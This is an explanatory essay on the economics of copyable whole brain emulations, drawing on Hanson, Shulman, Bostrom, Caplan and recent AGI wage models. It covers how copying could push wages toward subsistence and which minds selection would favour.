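# Competition and selection in an economy of copyable emulated workers

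## What an economy of emulated workers is

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. The resulting program, called an *emulation*, would reproduce the brain closely enough to behave and work as that person would. Nobody has made one. Since the 1990s, a small group of economists and philosophers has asked how an economy would work if emulations were cheap and did most of the work. Employers could then copy a skilled worker much as they now copy a file. These writers take the technology as given and use fairly ordinary economics and evolutionary reasoning to work out how it would affect wages, the choice of whom to copy, human values and the balance of power.

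### Running a brain without understanding it

Emulation would not require a theory of how the mind works. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared it to porting, which means moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer can port a program without understanding its design, as long as she understands the language it is written in.

To emulate a brain, neuroscientists would first learn how each type of small unit in it, such as a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells, changes state when signals reach it. They would then take apart one particular brain and record every unit, its current state and its connections. Finally, they would connect models of the units in the recorded pattern and run them together on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the emulation should respond as the original brain would, even if its builders have no idea how it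 thinks. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford, treats as a hypothesis the claim that a database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which they change, should be enough to emulate it.

Sandberg and Bostrom also separate emulation from simulation, and give the difference a formal statement. Describe a brain by a state x(t) that changes under inputs I according to a rule f, and that yields outputs O through a second rule g:

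x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, *simulates* the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

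An emulation can't be expected to match a brain's behaviour exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. This standard is enough for economic purposes, because a law firm that hires an emulated lawyer needs it to practise law as the original does, but doesn't need it to predict what she would have said on a given afternoon.

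The economic argument does not depend on whether an emulation would feel anything, because a program that works like a person competes with people either way. An emulation does need some contact with the world. Hanson expected one without any to go mad, but thought that crude eyes and fingers would be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics. All of this is theory for now, and *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) notes that nobody has uploaded even a fly.

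### Copying, speed and saving

An operator can copy an emulation's current state onto blank hardware, creating a second worker with the same memories, skills and habits. The two diverge from then on. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's later book gives the example of Google having a thousand openings for programmers. Today Google has to find a thousand people, each of whom took years to raise and educate. With emulations, it could find one outstanding programmer and copy her a thousand times. If she took a training course costing $1 million before being copied, the cost would be $1,000 per worker. The saved mind from which an employer makes working copies is called the *template*.

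An emulation can also run faster or slower than a biological brain. Its *speed-up* is its speed divided by that of a biological brain, and *subjective time* is time as the emulation experiences it, as opposed to calendar time. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) takes hardware cost to be roughly proportional to speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A faster emulation therefore finishes work sooner and costs more per calendar hour, but costs about the same per subjective hour.

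The employer gains coordination as well as time. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) imagined a firm of 341 people in which every manager has four subordinates, so the levels hold 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 people. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another. One emulation running 21 times faster could do all their jobs for about the same hardware bill, without needing those meetings.

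Emulations could also run slowly to retire on small savings. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an emulation with $10 in savings that earns 1% interest a year, when a year at human speed costs $100. The interest is ten cents a year, which pays for a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. At that speed, the emulation would live through one subjective week in about 19 calendar years.

The benefits of running a worker faster are limited. In the early years, most colleagues would be biological humans and most equipment would run at a pace that suits them, so a very fast worker would spend expensive hardware time waiting. Communication delays also become more noticeable at higher speeds. Hanson estimates that two emulations running at a thousand times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay.

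Finally, an emulation's owner or operator can save its state as a *snapshot* and restore it later. An emulation whose hardware burns can resume from its latest snapshot, losing only the experience since then. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) described a more radical use. Because people's output varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom, an employer could save a worker at her best, start a copy from that snapshot for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of under an hour.

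An emulated surgeon who needs no memory of yesterday's patients can sleep well once and be saved on waking. When a copy tires, it finishes its operation and a fresh copy takes the next one. If people need eight hours' sleep for every sixteen awake, an ordinary emulation occupies 24 hours of hardware to supply at most 16 hours of work. Starting fresh copies from the snapshot lets the hardware spend the other eight hours on work too. However, nothing a copy learns lasts, and the method requires minds that will agree to end. A copy made for one task and then ended is a *short-lived copy*, or a "spur" in Hanson's vocabulary.

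### What the standard scenario assumes

Hanson's version of this world has become the reference case. Most disagreement with it comes from a few assumptions, which do not all support the same conclusions.

An emulation economy requires emulations that work about as well as people in nearly every job. They could reach that level in some jobs before others. Hanson expected programmers to face competition from emulations earlier than janitors would, because the first emulations would have poor bodies.

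The scenario also assumes that people cannot yet do much with an emulated mind except run it. In the 2012 talk, Hanson assumes that engineers cannot combine parts of different minds, merge two copies that have diverged, or extract the musical part of a mind and use it alone. In the book, he allows a limited set of adjustments. This assumption lets him apply ordinary social science, because a mind that nobody can redesign remains recognisably human. Shulman relies on the assumption less. He imagines experimenters who try different teaching methods or software changes on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. They could improve minds by trial and error with little understanding of how those minds work, so substantial modification may begin sooner than the reference case assumes.

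In the standard scenario, many competing suppliers rent out hardware at a market price, with little regulation. Hanson's argument also requires enough emulations that are willing to copy themselves and that do not band together to keep wages up. He states both conditions in a passage of his book that Bryan Caplan reproduced in a review for Econlib. In 1994 Hanson argued that even a few such minds in a trade would be enough, as long as they could not conspire. Under these conditions, pay gradually falls towards a *subsistence wage*, just enough to cover the hardware, energy, cooling and communication that keep an emulation running.

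The last assumption is that emulation arrives before artificial intelligence of comparable ability. The title of the 1994 essay presents this as an "if", and the book assumes that other approaches to AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations appear. If this is wrong, employers might never need much emulated labour. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) identified the underlying premise, that human-level intelligence is hard to understand, as one of the most uncertain in the book.

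In his talk, Hanson sorts his forecasts by how much they assume. Some would follow from any machine worker that people can copy, while others require emulations in particular. The table sorts the main claims in the literature the same way.

| Conclusion | What it needs | Would any copyable machine worker do? |
|---|---|---|
| The economy doubles in weeks or months instead of about 15 years | Factories that can turn out workers as fast as other machines | Yes |
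| Wages fall close to the cost of running a mind | Workers as able as people, competitive hardware rental, enough willing minds, no effective limit on copying | Yes |
| A few hundred people supply most of the workforce | The conditions for falling wages, and minds that differ in ability and resist redesign | In part: a few designs might dominate, but they need not descend from people |
| Workers still fall in love, gossip and argue | Emulations with little redesign | No |
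| Groups whose members accept deletion for the group's sake outcompete others | Free copying and deletion, some minds willing to end, strong competition | Probably |

Readers who expect AI to arrive before emulations can set aside the predictions about emulated workers' love affairs and still keep much of the wage argument. That argument is doubtful if governments restrict copying effectively, whether the workers are emulations or AI.

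### How the literature developed

Science fiction featured uploaded minds long before anyone worked out their economics. Hanson's 1994 essay appeared in *Extropy*, a futurist magazine, after discussions on a mailing list in the same circle. It applied two familiar mechanisms to minds that can be copied cheaply. Copies compete, which pushes wages down, and the minds most willing and able to live on low wages multiply, which changes the values of the population. The second mechanism is *selection*, in which minds become more numerous when their traits bring in more resources for making copies.

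In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, warned that unrestrained competition among emulated minds could lead to a future without happiness, humour or even conscious experience. His contribution was to treat the outcome of selection as a possible catastrophe for everything people care about, even if the economy kept growing.

Shulman turned to the relations between copies. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010), a seminar given at Oxford on 27 January, covered intelligent software of any origin, while his paper of the same year concentrated on emulations. He added the idea of the *superorganism*, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such groups would be more productive than self-concerned individuals, and they could also staff an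 army or a police force with copies that share the same loyalties. Bostrom had warned of endless competition, but superorganisms might bring competition to an end by producing a single dominant power.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumed that emulations, which he calls "ems", would be cheap. He chose the most likely or simplest value for each unknown and worked out the consequences for topics as varied as cooling pipes, city layout, law, retirement and swearing. Caplan called the result hard social science fiction, meaning that it tries to respect the known regularities of social science as hard science fiction respects physics. The 2018 revised edition is 18% longer. Because Hanson wrote both the founding essay and the only book-length treatment among these works, much of the later criticism assumes his framework and disputes particular steps.

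### Predicting a world and approving of it

Much of this is unpleasant to read, but Hanson has said repeatedly that a forecast is not a recommendation. In 1994 he suggested that someone might use drugs or torture on copies to speed up changes in their values, but added that he did not advocate such experiments. In the book he tries to describe what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it", because people can hardly steer the future without knowing where it would go otherwise. The low-regulation market is not a recommendation either. Economists use it as a baseline, and in the 2012 talk Hanson said he was not arguing against regulation.

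The separation is less clean in practice, because Hanson evaluates the emulation world in the book's closing chapters. He finds that it scores well if one counts how many creatures have lives they consider worth living. He also recommends faster progress in modelling brain cells. Caplan accused Hanson of trying to convince readers that they will like this future once they have it, while neglecting the biological humans readers care about. Shulman accepts much of the same economics but is alarmed by it, and recommends that people select and test the first emulations for good character before competition selects among them.

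Hanson asks only that readers repelled by the emulation world try hard to see it as its residents would before disowning them. The Slate Star Codex review grants that those residents might be content working eighteen hours a day, but points out that this would be because employers had copied people who like such lives. The review suggests that someone who knows this may still prefer the values of the present and fight for them.

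## Why wages would fall to the cost of running a mind

Hanson's argument about wages starts from one worker's decision. In the 1994 essay, he imagined a contract lawyer who is already an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no view on whether the world should contain more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy would have to start with only her skills and memories.

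Hanson thought a contract lawyer might plausibly agree to be copied if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That depends largely on money. The copy can earn a contract lawyer's wage and may start with savings that pay interest. If the wage and interest together cover the lowest standard of living she considers acceptable, she has no reason to refuse.

When lawyers earn much more than that minimum, the copy can borrow the money for its hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. The lender could be the original lawyer or an outside investor, and Hanson expected the contract to share risk, more like a joint investment than an ordinary loan. Emulations therefore don't need to be rich for copying to happen, as long as wages are high enough to repay lenders.

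Now suppose the lawyer does care about having copies. She may like the company and dislike the competition, but she will still make a copy if the expected income is above some minimum. Her copies have the same preferences, so they keep copying until pay falls to that minimum. Other lawyers may have higher minimums and stop copying sooner, which leaves more of the work to the lawyer with the lowest minimum. Pay across the trade falls to roughly that level. There are then more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them are copies of that lawyer, and many of the original lawyers have left because they won't work for so little.

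Pay here means pay for a given amount of work, because a faster emulation earns more per calendar hour but also costs more to run.

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quoted for Econlib, Hanson argues that most of the pay premium for being cleverer or healthier than other workers would disappear. Employers pay that premium because such people are scarce, and copying would make the best lawyer as plentiful as any other. Wages would still differ enough to cover the cost of training. Since lawyers would no longer cost so much more than janitors, firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

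### Two limits on the fall

Hanson gave two reasons why the copying might stop. It could reach a limit set by values, where almost no capable and versatile emulation thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage, or a limit set by subsistence, where emulations cannot live on less. He defined subsistence as the point at which a further cut in an emulation's living standard would reduce its productivity, and hence its pay, so much that it couldn't afford even the lower standard. Subsistence therefore covers more than electricity, and includes rest or company if a mind works badly without it.

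If their values stop wages from falling to subsistence, emulations earn enough for a life they would choose to copy. Otherwise, they can afford only what keeps them working.

Hanson agreed that people's current values, if they lasted, would keep wages from falling that far, because few people who would make productive emulations would accept subsistence pay. But he expected selection to change those values. Ordinary competition is enough to bring pay down to the lowest sum that some capable mind accepts. His forecast that this sum would fall to the bare cost of running a mind is less certain, because it requires either a few very unusual volunteers or a population whose values shift.

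### Why Malthus was wrong about people after 1800

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence whenever population can grow faster than output. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the economy of that period as

Y = A · F(T, L)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, T is land and L is labour. Land was fixed and technology improved very slowly. Each extra worker therefore added less than the one before, and population grew until the last worker added only enough to live on.

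After the Industrial Revolution, capital K replaced land in the equation, and people can build more capital. Technology also began to improve faster than population grew. Labour became the scarce input because the number of machines could grow much faster than the number of workers. In the advanced economies, both output and the return to labour rose about 20-fold. Caplan calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but he thinks it applies once people can copy minds like software.

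Hanson doubted that humans had permanently escaped subsistence wages. He noted that the Hutterites, a religious group in North America, had averaged nine children per family for a century, and that minorities like them might eventually make up most of the population. But this would take many generations, and in the meantime the economy can grow faster than the population. Emulations would remove this delay because a new copy is already an adult with a profession, so their numbers could grow as fast as factories can make hardware and lenders can finance it.

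Fast copying lowers wages only if workers multiply faster than the other things they need to be productive.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the mechanism works. Suppose output depends on other capital, K, such as buildings and factory equipment, and on the number of workers, L:

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

This is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard form in economics. Under competition, the wage equals the *marginal product* of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. Here that is

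w = 0.6 × (K/L)^0.4

Workers as a group always receive 60% of output, and the owners of K receive the other 40%. At the start, a million workers earn $100,000 each. Then emulations arrive that work exactly as well as people and cost $5,000 a year to run, while K stays fixed.

An employer who can rent a mind for $5,000 to do $100,000 worth of work will want more of them. The wage is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power −0.4. For the wage to fall 20-fold, from $100,000 to $5,000, the number of workers must therefore rise by a factor of 20^2.5, or about 1,790. Output rises by a factor of 20^1.5, or about 89.

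| Wage | Workers, as a multiple of the start | Output and capital owners' income, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $50,000 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| $30,000 | 20 | 6.1 |
| $10,000 | 316 | 32 |
| $5,000 | 1,790 | 89 |

Total output grows 89-fold, from about $167 billion to $14.9 trillion. The income of those who own the fixed capital rises from $67 billion to about $6 trillion. Total wages also rise 89-fold, to $8.9 trillion, but nearly 1.8 billion workers now share them. An emulation spends its whole wage on keeping itself running, and a human worker who owns no capital has lost 95% of her income.

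The final size of the workforce depends on the lowest wage that any group of capable minds will accept. If every capable mind refused to copy itself for less than $30,000, the workforce would stop growing at about 20 times its original size, as the $30,000 row shows. It would grow to 1,790 times its original size if a single group were willing to accept $5,000.

Better technology would not raise pay for long. If every worker became twice as productive, wages would double at first, and then copying would resume until they were back at $5,000. There would then be 5.7 times as many workers on the same pay. More capital would have a similar effect. With ten times as much capital, it would take about 17,900 times the original number of workers to bring the wage down to $5,000. But if capital kept growing as fast as the number of workers, the wage would never fall, because each worker would have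 as much equipment as before. The result depends on the assumption that minds are easier to multiply than everything else.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a production function of the same form, with AI capital as a perfect substitute for labour, so a fixed amount of AI capital can always replace one worker. In this model, more AI capital lowers both the wage and the rent that AI capital earns. Owners of emulation hardware would face the same fall in rent. The gains in the invented example go to the owners of whatever remains scarce, and hardware that anyone can manufacture doesn't stay scarce for long.

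### Where the premises could fail

Hanson's argument requires only a few minds willing to copy themselves, and they don't have to work in the trade already. If lawyers earn more than the lowest wage a willing emulation would accept plus the cost of learning law, a lender can profit by paying for that emulation to study law. Existing lawyers' reluctance to copy themselves therefore protects their wages only temporarily.

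A *clan*, meaning all the copies that descend from one person, might limit its own numbers to keep wages up. Hanson expected some clans to make this decision centrally instead of letting each copy make further copies as it pleased. Suppose that one clan in the invented example controlled the entire supply of emulations and wanted the largest total income after running costs. Each additional worker would slightly lower everyone else's pay, so it would add only 60% of the going wage to the clan's revenue. The clan would stop copying when this amount equalled the $5,000 running cost. The workforce would then be about 500 times the original, and the wage would be about $8,300, more than 90% below its original level despite the clan's perfect monopoly.

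If employers hire many more workers when wages fall, a clan of copies can earn more by growing. But cheaper specialists in an obscure branch of tax law would not create much more tax work, so a clan that controlled that branch would earn more by staying small. Restricting numbers could therefore keep pay high in narrow trades until a rival clan learned the work.

Training costs also keep prices above the cost of running a mind. Hanson compared emulated labour to software, which is expensive to create but cheap to copy, and sells for far more than the cost of one more copy. Suppose a clan spends $10 million training one member, whose copies each work for ten years. Ignoring interest, 100,000 copies would each need to earn only an extra $10 a year to pay for the training. If the trade had room for only 100 copies, each would need an extra $10,000 a year, which is twice its running cost. The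 forecast of subsistence wages is therefore most convincing for common jobs.

Slow absorption of emulations into the workforce would affect how long wages take to fall more than how far they fall. People learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, so running faster would not help an emulation learn a job much sooner while its colleagues were biological humans. The delay would give people time to adjust. It would also give investors time to build more of the other capital, which would slow the fall further.

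For work that needs a body, the wage floor is the combined cost of a mind and a body. If a mind cost $5,000 a year and a robot suitable for cleaning cost $25,000, an emulated cleaner would cost $30,000, and human cleaners could still earn up to that amount after office wages had collapsed. But they would also have to compete with people who had lost office jobs. Hanson expected better robot bodies to open most trades to emulations eventually.

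He also saw a disadvantage in copying one mind too often. A large clan would think alike, which could hurt it in trades that depend on new ideas. In contract law, he thought this similarity might help, since clients could rely on the reputation of a standardised lawyer.

### Machines that raise wages before they lower them

Pay has risen over two centuries as machines have improved, so anyone who predicts that machines will cut wages has to explain why they haven't already. Hanson's later paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, explains this by separating two effects. A machine *complements* workers when it makes their jobs more valuable by doing its own job well, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant. It *substitutes* for workers when it takes over their jobs. The same technology can do both, and the balance between the two effects changes as the technology gets cheaper.

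His simplest model has the production function

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U

Here M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, H is human labour and U is labour by machines that can replace people, including emulations. The exponents α, β and γ measure how much each input matters. Ordinary computers and machine minds both cost P to build, and P falls steadily.

While P is high, as it is today, a machine mind is a worse investment than an ordinary computer, so nobody builds one and U is zero. The human wage is then αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person. Cheaper computers raise output, which raises wages.

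When P falls far enough, machine minds become worth building. Investors then put money into both kinds of machine until the two earn the same return, which ties the wage to the price of computers:

w = (I + d) × P

where I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which P is falling. If both rates are steady, the wage falls exactly as fast as P. When computer prices halve every two years, so do wages. Growth meanwhile speeds up from 4.3% to 45% a year, on parameter values that Hanson calls conservative.

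Under the equation, the wage falls at the same rate as the price of hardware, so an hour of an emulation's work always buys the same amount of hardware. An emulation that spends its pay mostly on hardware is no poorer than before, but a human who has to buy food is much poorer unless food gets cheaper as quickly as computers do.

In Hanson's first version, machine minds suddenly become good at every human job. His second version ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than machines, and machines take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. At any time, people and machines can do one border job at the same cost, and the human wage equals the machine wage multiplied by the human advantage in that job. As the border moves to jobs where people are much better, this multiplier grows and can offset the falling machine wage. If the human advantage has an upper limit, the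 multiplier eventually stops growing, and human wages then fall almost as fast as computer prices. If the advantage has no limit and rises steeply enough, human wages can keep rising.

The transition could be quick even if machines take over jobs one by one. Suppose the human advantage is three times greater in a job three-quarters of the way up the order than in a job one-quarter of the way up. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

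Hanson allowed that human wages could recover if people keep spending a constant share of income on services that only a human can provide, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. Human wages would then rise with total output. This would help biological humans but not emulations, whom customers might not count as human.

The model also has weaknesses. It assumes that investors can create machine minds instantly, that capital doesn't wear out, and that computer prices will keep falling at a steady rate. It also assumes that doubling every input would produce less than double the output, which makes crowding more likely. Hanson chose that assumption to keep his growth estimates modest, but it is less cautious when applied to wages.

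### Recent models of manufactured labour

Economists have returned to the subject because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a person can. Korinek writes the production function for the age of AGI as Y = A · F(K, L + M), where M now stands for computing power and robots that can replace workers. Labour becomes reproducible again, as it was for Malthus, and loses the scarcity that made wages rise after 1800.

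In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages by dividing work into small tasks and ranking them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines take over more tasks and people move to those that remain. At first this raises wages, because machines make the economy more productive and the human tasks are still a bottleneck. Eventually too many people compete for too few tasks, and wages fall. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise quickly until machines can do roughly 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%.

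Building more capital can delay the fall, and wages can even rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. That condition is unlikely to hold in an emulation economy, because an emulation can by definition do whatever mental work the original person could. Emulation resembles the case in which machines can do every task, where Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse no matter how much people save. Human wages could still hold up if society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge.

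Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees with Hanson about what sets wages but not about how low they go. In his model, AGI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. A worker competing with it earns the value of the computing power needed to replace her, which can be high even as labour's share of total income tends to zero. Suppose that replacing an accountant takes one unit of computing power that could produce $150,000 a year in some other use. Nobody would rent out that unit for less, so the accountant can still earn $150,000, however little electricity the machine uses.

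Restrepo also shows that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and carried on as before, they would produce what they used to produce. If they were earning less than this in the AGI economy, total output would rise when they left, and a competitive economy would already have made that change. The result applies to workers as a whole, so particular workers can still lose.

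The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to bid against the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this and shows that the total of wages and income from such scarce inputs would still rise. The invented example fits this weaker result. Its fixed capital is a third scarce input, so the original workers lose 95% of their pay, but the combined income of those workers and the capital owners rises from $167 billion to almost $6 trillion.

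How far wages fall therefore depends on what remains scarce once minds are plentiful. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) gives different answers for the near and distant future. In the near term, ordinary infrastructure could be the scarce input, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But AGI might speed up construction and invention, so wages could stay level or rise for many years.

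In the long run he expects land and energy to be the limiting factors, because technology cannot improve forever. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more minds lowers the wage even if capital grows with them. The wage can then fall to the cost of the energy an AGI uses, which could be lower than the cost of keeping a human alive.

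Some economists reply that people would always have a *comparative advantage* in something, meaning that they would give up less by doing that work than a machine would. The Epoch AI article accepts that people would still have work to do, but notes that it might not pay enough to buy food. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are personal estimates, not results from the model, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to hire people.

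## Which minds would be copied most

The competition that lowers wages also changes who does the work. Employers and lenders choose which minds to copy, and their combined choices determine what the working population is like.

*Selection among templates* changes how common existing minds are without altering them, whereas editing changes a mind itself. A hospital that wants calmer surgeons could select for calm by running trial copies of fifty surgeons and making further copies of only the calmest. Or it could edit one surgeon's emulation so that she no longer panics.

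Minds can be selected for copying without anyone understanding how they work, so selection can operate even if, as Hanson assumes, engineers can hardly redesign a mind. But selection can't produce a trait that none of the available people have. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all emulations to stay near the human psychological range.

Employers could choose both whom to emulate and how to adjust the emulation. Hanson expects wages to fall to within about a factor of four of hardware costs by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments. If every adjustment worked on every person, employers would have a million pairings to choose from.

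### How low wages pick out certain people

The people who still agree to be copied as pay falls must be good at the job and value their lives even when life is hard. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected the values of a few early emulations, those willing to work for the least pay, to dominate quite soon. Values would then change more slowly, because they could shift only as minds aged or adjusted to extreme circumstances.

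Copying makes selection much more exact than human reproduction does. Copies of an unusually hardy and talented lawyer start with exactly her talents and values, while her children will differ from her and pick up other values from friends and teachers.

Lenders would speed up this selection. A copy repays its loan from what is left of its wage after expenses. Suppose the wage is $8,000 a year and hardware costs $5,000. A candidate who insists on $2,000 of comforts a year can repay $1,000, while one who is happy with $500 can repay $2,500. A lender would prefer the second candidate, and would search for someone like her if such people were rare. Ordinary evolution is slower because such people have to appear and then outnumber the others. Hanson thought investors would look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values".

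He also expected some new variation within large families of copies. A member of a million-copy family would have a strong reason to differ from the others in some way, and might develop different values while trying. Lenders could then choose among copies as well as originals.

### Billions of copies of a few people

Hanson suggested in 1994 that billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job. This would require either that scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or that hardware be so cheap that even the earliest emulations run very fast. An employer who needs another lawyer will copy an existing emulated one if scanning is expensive. Cheap hardware would let the first emulations build up experience before anyone else is scanned. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would gain a century of extra practice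 from a one-year head start.

Hanson used this reasoning to argue against delaying emulation. If politicians held up scanning, computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the first emulations would be cheaper to copy and would run faster when they appeared. This would give them a larger advantage over latecomers. He concluded that people who care about equality should want the technology sooner.

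The argument depends on what causes the delay. A law that allowed scanning but postponed copying would let thousands of people prepare to enter the market on the same day. Emulation needs computers, scanners and models of brain cells, and Hanson similarly argues in his book that the transition depends on which arrives last. If cheap computers arrive last, he expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scanners or cell models arrive last, he expects a narrow one, presumably because hardware would already be cheap when the first few people were emulated.

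In the book, Hanson also increases the number of founders. Most emulations would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, whom he compares to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks so few people would still supply all the variety the economy needs.

A thousand originals seem more plausible than a few dozen, at least in common jobs, because employers can spread the cost of a scan, like the cost of training, over many copies. If scanning a new accountant cost $100 million and the market had room for 10 million copies of her, the scan would add $10 to the cost of each copy. She would need to be only slightly better than the existing accountants to be worth scanning. In a trade with room for only 1,000 copies, the same scan would add $100,000 per copy, so the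 people scanned early would be fairly safe from later competitors.

The people best suited to the work may not be the first ones available for scanning. Hanson expects the earliest scans to destroy the brain. He points out in *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the first people scanned must therefore either expect decent treatment as emulations or be killed against their will. In 1994 he guessed that many of them might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if legal permission to dissect their brains was easier to get. In the book, he expects early scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and later scans to favour younger people, who are better able to learn.

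### What selection rewards in the long run

Once many emulations can live on very little, accepting low pay no longer distinguishes them. Hanson expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever earned the highest long-term financial return for a *lineage*, meaning a copy and all the copies descended from it. Emulations pay directly for new copies of themselves, so a lineage that invests well can afford more members.

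Lineages that are reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground because they pass up profitable investments. Lineages that copy themselves recklessly would also lose ground, though not at first. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. One makes only copies that pay for themselves, and its wealth grows 10% a year. The other likes having copies around and keeps twice as many per dollar of wealth, but many of them earn less than they cost, so its wealth grows only 2% a year. The reckless lineage has more members for the first nine years. After 20 years it has fewer than half as many as its rival.

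This kind of selection removes only spending that fails to raise long-term productivity, so it doesn't make emulations as poor as possible. Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change, even though a child would usually be a poor investment when experienced adults were so cheap to copy.

Selection would also favour emulations willing to take risks. Suppose a copy can take a safe job that pays its lineage $50,000, or a venture with a one in ten chance of paying $600,000. If the venture fails, the copy runs out of money and loses its hardware. Many people would refuse the venture. But a lineage that sends 1,000 copies into unrelated ventures can expect about 100 successes and $60 million, compared with $50 million from the safe jobs. Hanson expected evolution to favour emulations who regarded a failed copy as a loss of recent memories, like forgetting a party after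 drinking too much.

This near-neutral attitude makes sense only for risks that a lineage can spread across many members. Suppose instead that the lineage repeatedly stakes all its wealth on a gamble that multiplies it by either 2.5 or 0.3 with equal probability. Each gamble yields an average gain of 40%, but one win and one loss leave the lineage with 75% of its original wealth, and a long series will almost certainly ruin it. A lineage that wants to last should therefore judge shared gambles by the logarithm of wealth, which gives large losses more weight.

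A footnote to the 1994 essay allows for this by combining neutrality towards risk over the long term with roughly logarithmic values for returns in short, independent periods. In *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (1997) cited work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual reproduction selects for investors with logarithmic preferences, accurate beliefs and as much patience as possible. He concluded that the future might belong to patient, risk-averse minds. This conclusion can be reconciled with the 1994 position if emulations take risks with individual copies but are cautious with the wealth of the whole lineage.

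Hanson's 1994 account of how values evolve drew on an economic model of ordinary human reproduction. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) modelled an economy in which population size adjusts to resources and natural selection acts on preferences. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given their resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People also follow the *golden rule* of saving, behaving as if they were maximising the total wellbeing per person of present and future generations, without giving later generations less weight.

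The preferences that selection favors in this model depend on the environment. In *Natural selection and saving* (2013), the economist Jason Collins explains that harsh environments select for a stronger preference for working and accumulating capital. This supports Hanson's view that selection can produce people who want to work and save, as well as people who want many descendants.

Collins also explains that the model's discount rate, the rate at which people mark down future benefits, should match long-run population growth. If the same rule held for emulations whose numbers doubled every month, they would discount the future very steeply in calendar time and seem extremely impatient to biological humans. But a month lasts about 83 subjective years for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, so its discount rate would be only about 0.8% per subjective year, and it would seem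 quite patient to itself.

However, the model predicts the end result of selection and is little help in estimating how long selection takes to get there. Collins notes that people in Western countries save at well below the golden-rule rate, so either selection hasn't yet adapted people to modern life or the model leaves out something important, such as risks that affect everyone at once.

### Would employers want robot-like workers?

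Bryan Caplan accepted that only a tiny, hand-picked group of people would be copied, but thought Hanson had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. In his review for Econlib, he asked why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any private life who serve their employers without complaint. If employers chose such unusual people, Hanson could not infer how emulations would behave from how people usually behave.

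Caplan developed the idea in *Hanson's Predictions*, a post on his blog Bet On It. Robot-like emulations would care about doing a good job for their human owners and would hardly notice events that upset other people. They would have little personality, rarely disagree and have no reason to form clans.

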